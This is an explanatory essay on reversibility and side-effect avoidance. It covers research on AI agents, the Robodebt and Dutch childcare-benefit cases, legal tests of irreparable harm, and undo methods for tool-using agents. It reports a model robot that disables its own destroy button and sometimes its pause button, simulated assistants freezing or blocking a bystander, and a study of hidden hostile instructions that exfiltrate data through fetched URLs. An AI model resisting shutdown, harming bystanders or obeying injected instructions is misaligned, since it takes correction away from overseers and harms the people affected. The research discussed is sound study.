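The method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* rewards an agent for how quickly it could do other tasks later. An ordinary reward for reversibility is the special case in which the only possible future task is returning to the start.

Without a baseline, this reward measures the agent's average ability to reach many goals, which is close to Turner and colleagues' definition of power. In the sushi restaurant, it led the agent to take the customer's dish in every episode.

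The paper's remedy is to imagine two agents setting out for the same goal. One starts from the actual state, s, and the other from the inaction baseline, s′. The program counts the task as complete only when both have arrived. In a world without chance events, the value of future task i is then

min( V_i(s), V_i(s′) )

where V_i is how well the agent could do at that task. The agent gains nothing by becoming more capable than it would have been by default. The paper proves that in such worlds, this reward gives the agent no reason to do anything except what its present task requires. With this change, the agent left the sushi alone.

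In another test, an agent had to collect coins in a room where boxes stood in the way. Each coin disappeared when the agent picked it up, so the task was irreversible. An agent rewarded for reversibility pushed every box irreversibly out of place, both in a room with two boxes and in a room with three. An agent with no such reward did the same. With the future-task reward, the agent left neither box irreversibly out of place in the two-box room. For three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode.

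The method handles necessary irreversible steps much better than a plain reversibility reward does, but it still considers only the agent's own future tasks. Suppose the garden gate swings between two paths, so that opening Ana's path closes Ben's. While the robot stands at the gate, it can swing the gate back in one step, so none of its own future tasks takes more than one extra step. With γ = 0.99, it loses at most 1% of the value of any task, whichever path it closes. The doing-nothing baseline would discourage the robot from gaining abilities, but it wouldn't account for Ben's inability to move the gate.

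### Counting what other people stand to lose

*Be Considerate* (by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) adds other agents' rewards to the acting agent's own. When everyone acts at the same time, the acting agent receives

α₁ r₁ + Σ_i α_i E[r_i]

where r₁ is its own reward, E[r_i] is the reward that agent i probably received, and each α is a weight that the paper calls a caring coefficient.

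The main experiment resembles the locked gate. Two agents in a factory each need to make a box, but there is only one key. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can't complete its task. The table shows how each agent fared as the designers varied the weight the first agent gave to the second, with its weight on itself fixed at 1.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
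|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points any weight above 1/90. If that weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which loses it 8 more points and saves the second 8. A very small concern for others can therefore prevent a large loss, if the agent knows the loss would happen.

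The answer depends much more on the weights when people's interests conflict. In another example, a gardener loses 20 points whenever someone walks through the garden, which lies on the shortest way to the exit. An agent that gives the gardener a weight of 0 walks through. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because a later walker's trespass would count as a loss of 200. The fence protects the gardener but forces the later walker to take the longer route.

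The designer also has to choose how to combine people's interests. In a third example, several agents will want to play with a doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. If the acting agent maximises the average benefit, it moves the doll closer to most of them. If it considers only whoever would be worst off, it minimises the longest walk to the doll. If it counts losses but not gains, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one agent's walk longer.

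This method could give the right answer for the swinging gate if the robot knew what each path was worth. If Ana's path is worth 5 points and Ben's 20, equal weights favour Ben. But the paper acknowledges that agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that suitable weights may be hard to find. It also leaves open how to get a realistic estimate of what others want.

The formula above counts what happens to others at every step, so it could include the temporary pain of the patient in the hoist. A second version of the method, for agents that act one after another, counts what happens to others only once the acting agent has finished, so it would miss that pain.

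### Helping without knowing the goal

It would be simpler if a robot could protect people's options without knowing what they wanted. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tried this with empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can influence the future:

E(s) = max over p of I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of the person's actions, S_T is the state T steps later, and p is a probability distribution over action sequences. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. If a person can reliably bring about any of k different states, their empowerment is log₂ k bits. For example, someone who can reach eight rooms has 3 bits, and someone locked in one room has 0. Du and colleagues multiply empowerment by a weight and add it to the assistant's reward.

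In the first experiment, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the centre of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal succeeded every time when it had two candidate goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% when the correct goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving the assistant no further clue. The assistant that increased empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials, but it took an average of 4.8 steps, compared with 2.57 for goal inference when one of the two candidates was correct.

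In one experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a program that could change their commands but didn't know the landing site. The success rate rose from 17% to 33% when the program's training included an approximate empowerment bonus, which rewards keeping options open. If the bonus was too large, though, the program tended to override the pilot and hover, because a hovering craft can still go to many places and a landed one can't. Too much weight on keeping options open can therefore prevent people from using them, just as a strict reversibility rule would prevent a cook from making an omelette.

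The bonus measured how widely the craft's final position varied under random commands. Because the pilot and the program controlled the same craft, the bonus couldn't distinguish what the pilot could do from what the program could do. In the survey, participants rated their control of the craft higher with the bonus, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

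An agent can also preserve the number of options while changing which ones exist. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, which could leave empowerment unchanged.

### The user and the bystander

Yang and colleagues tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps only its user. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with boxes and walls, and trained one assistant to increase the user's influence and another to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander had less influence with each assistant than with one that acted at random.

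| What the assistant can do | Increase the user's influence | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. When it could freeze the bystander for three steps, an assistant that served the user's goal often did so when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that increased the user's influence had less reason to do this, because its calculations already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

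The comparison with a random assistant makes some of the figures hard to interpret. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant left the box there. A random assistant might have freed the bystander by accident, but the trained one would not have reduced the bystander's options compared with an assistant that did nothing. The freezing and blocking are clearer cases of harm.

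In a preliminary test, the researchers trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's influence. Among 106 layouts where an assistant that helped only the user had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's influence rose in 52% and didn't change significantly in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward, and the researchers had no objective way to decide how much weight to give each person.

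In the swinging gate example, maximizing the sum can still give a poor answer. Suppose that Ana can reach 4 places with her path closed and 16 with it open, while Ben can reach 2 places when Ana's path is closed and only 1 when it is open. Opening Ana's path raises her influence from 2 bits to 4 and lowers Ben's from 1 bit to 0. The sum rises from 3 to 4, so a robot that maximizes the sum confines Ben.

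These results come from simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found a meaningful potential for disempowerment among their users. It did not examine how users might disempower one another through an assistant, leaving that to future work.

### Protecting the last choice

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that gives extra protection to people with few options. For each person h, they add up the squares of the chances of reaching each possible goal g:

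X_h = Σ_g V_h(g)²

The person's power is log₂ X_h. Squaring favours reliable options. Two goals that a person can certainly reach count as 2, while four goals with a 50% chance each count as 4 × ¼ = 1. The robot then tries to maximise the following total, which leaves out an exponent that affects trade-offs over time:

U = −Σ_h 1/X_h

For the swinging gate, U is −(1/4 + 1/2) = −0.75 with Ben's path open and −(1/16 + 1) ≈ −1.06 with Ana's path open. The robot therefore leaves Ben's path open, and would do so even if Ana could reach a million places, because no gain of hers could make up for Ben losing his last choice. Losses to people with many options are easier to offset. Taking one option from somebody with 100 is acceptable if another person with 100 gains two, or if a person with 200 gains five.

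They tested the measure in a small grid with one robot, one person and a locked door that only the robot could open. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is the right behaviour for Ana's gate, but the experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test conflicts between people.

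The protection also weakens as more people gain. Suppose that closing Ben's path would let both Ana and a neighbour reach five places instead of two. The sum of the 1/X terms would fall from 1.5 to 0.2 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.4, so the robot would take away Ben's last choice. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the limit. If the formula uses 1/X^ξ instead of 1/X, a person's last choice between two options is safe against gains by k others who have two options each, provided that

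k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, this protects Ben from one neighbour, and with ξ = 10 it protects him from 1,023. At the higher setting, the robot would keep his path open even if closing it gave a thousand such neighbours unlimited choice. The mathematics can't determine which setting is right. The formula also leaves out who owns the garden and whether Ben's second place is a hospital or an empty shed.

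The 2026 paper is theoretical, and some of its results apply well to irreversible decisions. Suppose that Ana, given two possible acts, orders the wrong one 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, asking her to confirm once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wanted from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because she may also make mistakes when confirming.

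Other results conflict with recoverability. The measure includes the robot's expected help, so if the robot reliably opens the gate on request, Ana has nearly as much power as if she knew the code, even though she still depends on its cooperation. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might, with a small probability, start to act at random or even against people's power. This would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

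Heitzig and Potham also find that, for most settings of their model, the robot would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not if it expected people to press the button too often or thought its help too valuable. They leave open whether this is undesirable. It is plainly undesirable for recoverability, since people who can't remove a faulty robot need its cooperation to recover from its mistakes.

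A handle on Ben's side of the gate would let him get back without relying on the robot's estimate of his options. If Ana had one too, each could undo what the robot did, but each could also shut the other out. They would then need to agree on who uses which path and when, and the robot would have to follow that agreement.

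## What remains after an automated decision has been reversed?

A government that has wrongly demanded money can cancel the debt, correct its files and send a refund. If we describe the world only by who owes what to whom, the probability of returning to the earlier state is then 1. Official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have examined two cases in which governments eventually did all this, but many of the people involved never returned to their earlier circumstances.

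### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme called Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered much longer periods. The system spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match, it sent a letter asking for an explanation, and anyone who couldn't supply enough evidence ended up with a debt.

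Suppose Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Because she earned nothing while claiming, she was entitled to the full amount and owes nothing. But the system averages her $26,000 earnings over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. It therefore calculates that she should have received only $50 a fortnight and owes 13 × $450 = $5,850.

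This was simple arithmetic, not machine learning, and the agency had good reason to distrust it. In 2014, before the scheme began, officials found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Government lawyers also warned that year that averaging might not comply with the law.

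The scheme wrongly claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement of a class action.

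By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaging about 29 times. The government neither appealed to a court to settle the question nor stopped the scheme, which ran for another two and a half years. Two departments also misled the ombudsman, who was investigating complaints, and so wasted what the royal commission considered one of the best chances to end the scheme. The agency could have cancelled the debts at any time in these years, so the return probability was 1.

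The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019 and decided in 2020 to reduce the affected debts to zero. By the time of the first settlement, the government had refunded $707.9 million and promised to refund the rest. The settlement added $112 million, mainly in place of interest. After $8.4 million in legal costs, that left an average of about $260 for each of the 394,000 people who shared it. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, thought the claims for distress were weak and saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

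The royal commission then made thousands of new documents public, and the claimants used them to argue that officials had known or been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026 another judge set aside the first settlement and approved a further $475 million (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment. Those who choose assessment can receive compensation for financial losses beyond the refund, up to $20,000 for certain non-financial losses, and up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the government stopped averaging.

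Money cannot make up for some losses. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the royal commission found at least three known suicides that resulted from the scheme and was confident there had been others. Under the new settlement, the estate of someone who died can claim funeral costs, and people who were close to them can claim for their own psychiatric illness. Beach wrote that for the suffering the scheme caused, "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

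### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch case was less automated. The authorities used risk profiles to help decide whom to suspect, but laws, officials and courts did much of the damage afterwards. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024) concludes that the authorities treated small mistakes as fraud, and that their risk-based checks made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion. It also finds that unsubstantiated risk scores made the consequences worse. NL Times (2020) reports that the tax authorities regarded dual nationality as suspicious.

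Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and demanded back everything they had ever received, sometimes because of a tiny error, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. Some lost their homes, and marriages broke up.

DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple whom the office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, their penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care.

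About 69,500 parents had applied for redress by the end of 2023, according to a progress report in the government's Officiële Bekendmakingen. The redress agency finished assessing them at the end of 2025. In answers published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), the government says about 60% of the parents it recognised as victims received the minimum of €30,000 and 40% received more. The average payment was about €40,400 and the total was over €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

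A flat minimum lets an agency pay parents without calculating each loss, but some will get more than they lost and others far less. Parents with larger losses can apply for more, and some are still doing so, according to a 2026 letter to parliament in the Officiële Bekendmakingen. Others have objected to their assessments. A parliamentary paper archived by 1848 puts the share who object at 17%, down from 24%, and the government aims to settle these objections by the end of 2026.

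DutchNews reports that the courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the benefits affair, but another of its articles that month says over 1,600, so the count is uncertain. Of 722 families that asked for help, 30 had obtained more visiting rights by early 2024, and in 23 cases the children were back home. The affair may not have caused every removal, since some families may have had other serious problems. Where it did, cancelling the debt didn't by itself bring the child back, because a court has to consider what is good for the child now, after years in another home.

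### What a refund leaves out

The simplest remaining loss is time without the money. Suppose the agency takes $2,000 and returns it three years later. Simple interest at 4% a year would add $240 to the refund. But The New Daily's *Robodebt victims told to borrow to pay* (2022) reports evidence that the agency told people to borrow or use their credit cards. At 20% a year, a $2,000 card debt costs $1,200 in simple interest over the same period, five times as much. The 2026 settlement can cover the difference, but only for people who prove it.

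Murphy notes that people often struggled to find the evidence they needed, such as payslips and bank statements from years earlier. If an appeal takes $400 worth of time and paperwork and has an 80% chance of success, it is worth making only for debts above $500, since 0.8 × 500 = 400. A system that makes many small errors can therefore leave most of them uncorrected even if everyone can appeal. The 29 tribunal rulings were also limited because each settled only one person's case, while the agency went on averaging everyone else's income.

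Severe harm can also make it harder for people to document it. One person who objected to the 2026 settlement pointed out that people in serious hardship often couldn't afford medical help or keep records, so they now have trouble proving what they suffered. The debt had taken away some of the means they needed to recover from it.

A wrong decision can also set off other events, which stay in place when someone reverses the decision. Suppose that for each month a false debt stands, a person has a 1% chance of losing something for good, such as a home or a marriage. The chance of getting through m months without such a loss is

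0.99^m

which is about 89% after one year and 62% after four. Among 1,000 people, correcting the error after a year leaves about 114 with a permanent loss, while correcting it after four years leaves about 383. The government can erase the debt just as completely on either date. The 1% is invented, and real risks would vary a great deal between people, but any steady risk makes delay costly in this way.

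Distress is a loss too, even when it passes. Murphy writes that many people felt shame at being wrongly branded welfare cheats. When the government corrects their files, they learn that it was wrong, but the friends and relatives who believed the accusation may not.

Finally, people may stop trusting the institution that wronged them. The Canberra Times reports that some people would not claim welfare again after a false debt, even in serious financial hardship. If Mia lost her job again and did not claim her $500 a fortnight for ten fortnights, she would lose $5,000, more than the average false debt. In a speech presenting the Dutch inquiry's report, its chair, Michiel van Nispen, said the victims' feeling that the rule of law did not apply to them cannot be repaired (Van Nispen, 2024).

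Lost trust also makes redress harder to deliver, because people have to come forward to claim it. About 125,000 people registered for the 2026 settlement, according to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young). Even if all of them were eligible, they would make up only 29% of the 433,000 people who received unlawful debts. The figure doesn't show how many of the others stayed away out of distrust and how many had moved, missed the notice or thought the sum too small to bother with.

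### How the law draws the line

Lawmakers and courts have their own tests for whether people can put an outcome right, and neither test is about return probability.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add new uses to the Act's list of high-risk AI, and sets out what it must consider. One factor is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed, given the technical means available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Another factor is whether EU law already offers effective redress, excluding claims for damages.

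This would cover the Dutch affair, in which the inquiry found violations of the rights to privacy and equal treatment, and the care robot that leaves a patient in agony and then puts the hoist back. Whether it would cover Robodebt is less certain. A false debt affects a person's property, but the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and that fairly describes a program that divides annual income by 26.

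The article doesn't define "easily" or say how small an effect on a right has to be before it stops mattering. Even a $5 overcharge refunded the next day briefly interferes with someone's property. If an agent applied the rule literally to each act, almost anything it did with personal data or money might count as hard to reverse, and the agent would be nearly as stuck as the robot whose state included a clock. The Commission can avoid this because it also weighs how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, and because it judges whole categories of use rather than single acts.

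Injunctions raise a different question. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In American federal courts, a person who wants one usually has to show, among other things, an injury that money can't adequately repair. In the terms economists use, the court asks whether there is a payment w such that

U(injured, m + w) = U(uninjured, m)

where m is the person's money and U is how well off they are. If there is, the court will usually leave the person to claim damages. The test is about compensation, so it doesn't matter whether the earlier state can come back. The table applies all three tests to some of the examples used so far.

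| Act | Can the earlier state be restored? | Easily reversible under Article 7? | Would money make it good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crush a cheap cup that nobody makes any more | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Leave a patient in agony, then put the hoist back | Yes | No | No |
| Delete the only copy of family photos | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| Collect a false debt and refund it with interest | Yes | No, if it harms a right | Usually yes |

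The injunction test works better than return probability for the cup and the patient. It also protects the photos, if the court knows what they mean to their owner. It works least well for the last row. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a federal employee on probation asked for an order to stop her dismissal while she appealed. The US Supreme Court refused because a temporary loss of income that will eventually be recovered doesn't usually count as irreparable. Under that reasoning, most people with a Robodebt letter would have had to wait for their refund, and the losses described above happened during the wait.

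American courts have treated the wait for a reversal as important in cases about fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments, because someone who is eligible may have nothing to live on until the mistake is found. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that officials could stop disability benefits without a prior hearing, partly because those benefits weren't based on financial need and a successful claimant would get back pay. The dissent pointed out that George Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

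*Mathews* also set out three factors to weigh: how much the person stands to lose, how likely an error is and how far more safeguards would reduce it, and what those safeguards would cost the government. A similar calculation applies to when an agent should ask a person before acting. A machine could estimate the likelihood of error from past decisions, as the Australian department did in 2014 when it compared debts calculated by averaging with those calculated manually.

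The rest is harder to automate. A program could look up the price of a replacement cup and flag any decision about health, benefits or custody of children. But it can't tell from a file that a family would rather have their photos than any sum of money, or that a $300 debt will leave someone without medicine. Even a perfect estimate of w wouldn't determine whether an agent may act. If an agent were allowed to cause any loss it could pay for, it could sell your bicycle without asking and send you the money. Courts award damages after harm has happened, but an owner can normally refuse a sale beforehand.

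The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not start or continue collecting a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. A program can follow that rule by checking whether a dispute is open, without having to value anybody's loss. People would keep their money while somebody looked at the evidence, so they would be less likely to lose a home over a mistake.

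Some people never dispute the debt because they have moved, feel ashamed or can't find their payslips. The rule wouldn't help them, so the agency has to get the decision right before it asks for money. According to the Attorney-General's Department, officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady. Mia's income hadn't been steady, so the older practice would have protected her even if she had never opened the letter.

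## How well does undo work for AI agents that use software?

Undo ought to work better in software than almost anywhere else, because a computer can copy a file exactly and restore it in a fraction of a second. Outside software, some losses can't be reversed at all. For example, a family that lived with a false debt for years can't get those years back from the agency.

Anthropic describes an AI agent as a model that repeatedly plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts until it has finished or needs a person's help. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details, such as "delete file" and the file's name. An ordinary program carries out the call, using whatever access the user has granted, and passes the result back to the model as text. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models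 to services such as calendars, databases and payment systems.

*Revisable by Design* separates the agent's own context from the state of the world. After an agent sends an email, software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, removing the agent's record of sending it, but the recipient still has the email.

People also have several ways to restore an earlier state. A snapshot is a copy of that state, saved before the agent acts. A version history keeps every change, as the program Git does for code. A soft delete hides data for a set time before erasing it. If none of these can bring back the earlier state, a compensating action may make up for the change, as when an agent cancels a booking and pays a fee. An approval prompt lets a person refuse a call before it runs, but it can't undo one that has already run. Similarly, a commit point holds back an email until the rest of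 the task has succeeded.

### Five classes of tool call

The five classes that Waghmare and Sufi use for tool calls assume that each call does what the agent asked.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to a result the user accepts | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance |
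| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act alone |

A call belongs in R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever the agent works for already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A log of every edit can meet the first condition and fail the other two.

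The third condition covers disclosure. If an agent posts a customer's address on a public page, a backup can restore the page, but the people who read the address still know it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards or there is a backup.

They labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of these, 333 change nothing, 31 are restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover from and 115 irreversible. So more than half of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible.

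Agents seem to use such tools rarely. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls appeared to be irreversible. The two figures are compatible because the first counts the tools available and the second counts how often agents call them. A tool for deleting databases is on the list even if nobody uses it, while an agent may read hundreds of files in an afternoon. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers usually keep a version history.

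A Claude model made these judgments from the instructions and conversation around each call. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the calls, though they checked the method against internal data where possible. Some of the actions may have been simulated. The model judged each call separately, so the figure can't include harm from combining several reversible steps.

Irreversible calls are rare, but a task with many calls can still be likely to include one. If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one (1 − 0.992^100). In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as those that involve emailing customers, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action.

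### How far the labels can be trusted

Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools. For most of them, Sufi approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Two tools stayed unrated for lack of evidence. Sufi's ratings of the other 148 matched the original label for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for 6.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. The review confirmed 58 of the 68 labels at the two extremes, "no effect" and "irreversible", but only 17 of the 80 in between. It confirmed the "restorable" label for only one of the 31 tools that had it. The program requires approval from R2 upwards, so under the reviewed ratings the other 30 tools, which now run without approval, would need a person's permission.

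Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who would have to repair it. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, because the only reviewer was a coauthor who had seen the AI's suggestions. But the match rate suggests that even people who agree on the definitions may disagree about whether a particular act is reversible.

Toolmakers' own marks are less informative. MCP lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but has no mark for an action that someone can compensate for. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their five classes, the results differed from their own labels for 118 of 481 tools. The marks would have let an agent skip an approval that the labels required for 20 tools, and would have required an approval that the labels did not for 41.

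They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see when different rules would have made the agent stop and ask. In 1,209 of the runs, the agent was doing harmless work. In the other 949, the agent read material that contained hidden hostile instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could trace 29 of those successes to a particular action.

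| Rule | Approvals in harmless runs | Attack actions stopped, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 1,904 | 29 |

The session guard treats any tool that can send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page counts as sending data out, because the address an agent requests can carry a secret to whoever runs the site. All eleven extra catches depended on this rule. When the researchers treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, the score went back to 18.

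The classes didn't reduce the number of questions, although distinguishing reversible changes from irreversible ones is supposed to spare people unnecessary questions. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, the program asked exactly as often as a rule that asked before every change. A replay also can't show what would have happened after a person said no, and Waghmare and Sufi draw no conclusion about harm prevented.

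### When undo erases a colleague's work

The same paper tested whether undo works when somebody else has edited the file in the meantime. An agent's tool edited a text file, and in some tests a colleague edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file they used, which differed only in character set and line endings.

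| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing else has changed | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to settle | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to settle | Left for a person to settle |

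Restoring the whole file always brought back the exact starting state, so the return probability was 1 throughout. In the second and third rows, returning to that state caused the damage.

The problem with undo is choosing which state to restore. Suppose a plan gives a budget of $500 and a meeting on Monday. The agent changes the budget to $5,000 by mistake, and a colleague then moves the meeting to Tuesday. Restoring the starting state would fix the budget but also move the meeting back to Monday. People want $500 and Tuesday, which is what the plan would contain if the agent had done nothing. Penalties for side effects need to use this inaction baseline for much the same reason.

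A merge is meant to reconstruct that baseline by comparing the original, the agent's version and the current one. This works if the colleague's edit didn't depend on the agent's. If the colleague saw the $5,000 and added a $4,000 order for chairs in another paragraph, the merge would restore the $500 budget but keep the order.

Databases and version histories had the same problem. In one test, the agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table, which returned the database exactly to its original state but lost the row. In another, a colleague saved a new version of some code after the agent saved one. The usual Git command for undoing the latest version then removed the colleague's version from the project's history instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file was still on the disk.

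To avoid overwriting later changes to a database entry, the program can restore the old value only if the entry still holds the value the agent wrote. In the tests, this method restored the entry when nobody had changed it since, and left later edits alone. But those edits always came before the undo began, so the tests didn't cover simultaneous writes.

Even when no colleague is involved, the same tool call can be reversible in one place and not in another. The researchers closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three browsers. But if the page saved every keystroke to the computer, the text always came back. So labeling "close tab" as simply reversible or irreversible would be wrong in some cases.

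### Looking for the way back before acting

POLAR, the checking program by Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to undo a call before allowing it. When the agent proposes a series of calls, the program works backwards from the last one, looks up each call's inverse in a list that a person wrote, and checks any conditions against the current records. For example, if an agent proposes booking a flight and then adding a bag, the inverse sequence would refund the bag and then cancel the flight.

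The score for an action that someone can only compensate for is

w × (1 − loss)

where w is the confidence of the person who wrote the entry. With w = 0.95 and a loss of 10%, the score is 0.855, which is above the program's threshold of 0.8. With a loss of 20% it is 0.76, and the program blocks the call.

POLAR doesn't run or simulate the inverse sequence, so Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis about recovery and not a proof. A sequence that looks sound before the call may also fail later if somebody has since changed the same record.

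In the retail tasks, the average reward of an agent based on GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 when POLAR blocked acts that are hard to undo. POLAR blocked 150 of the agent's attempts to process returns and 103 of its attempts to process exchanges, because both have effects outside the shop's own records. Customers often ask for returns and exchanges, so many of these blocks probably stopped the agent from doing its job.

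With a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, the average reward in airline tasks rose from 0.351 to 0.462. It isn't clear that the search for an inverse caused the gain. A separate test limited POLAR to exact inverses. No airline tool has one, so the program refused nearly every change. The average reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Perhaps a weak agent makes so many wrong changes that blocking nearly all its changes improves its results.

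*Revisable by Design* uses reversibility to let a user change the request while the agent is working. The paper sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those that are irreversible. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the earliest conflicting action that is irreversible or can only be compensated for. It goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed, and makes a new plan.

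Suppose an agent has taken ten steps to arrange an indoor dinner, including booking a restaurant at step seven, when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. The program keeps the first six steps, cancels the restaurant and continues from the end of step six. The paper proves that restarting there minimizes the total effort lost to compensating actions (such as the cancellation) and discarded work, if going back further never reduces either.

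In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the program discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, while starting from scratch discarded 11.41. Another language model rated the results out of 5. The two methods scored 3.07 and 3.17, too close to tell apart. An agent that ignored the new instruction scored 1.99, and one that knew the final request from the start scored 3.79. The tools were simulated, so the runs did not test how real guests would be affected by receiving an invitation and then a correction.

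The paper gives an email followed by a correction as an example of compensation. Waghmare and Sufi would count the same email as irreversible if it went to an outsider, and Anthropic's study counts an email to a customer as irreversible. I think each view is right about some emails. A correction sent the day before a dinner repairs nearly all the harm from an email that gave the wrong time, but a correction repairs none of the harm from an email that contained a list of salaries. A program that looks only at the tool's name will treat both emails alike.

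*Revisable by Design* also argues that better planning can't reduce the loss from an irreversible act once an agent has taken it. People can reduce it only by changing the tools or delaying such steps. A cloud company made a change of this kind in April 2026, after an agent deleted a customer's database.

### The PocketOS deletion

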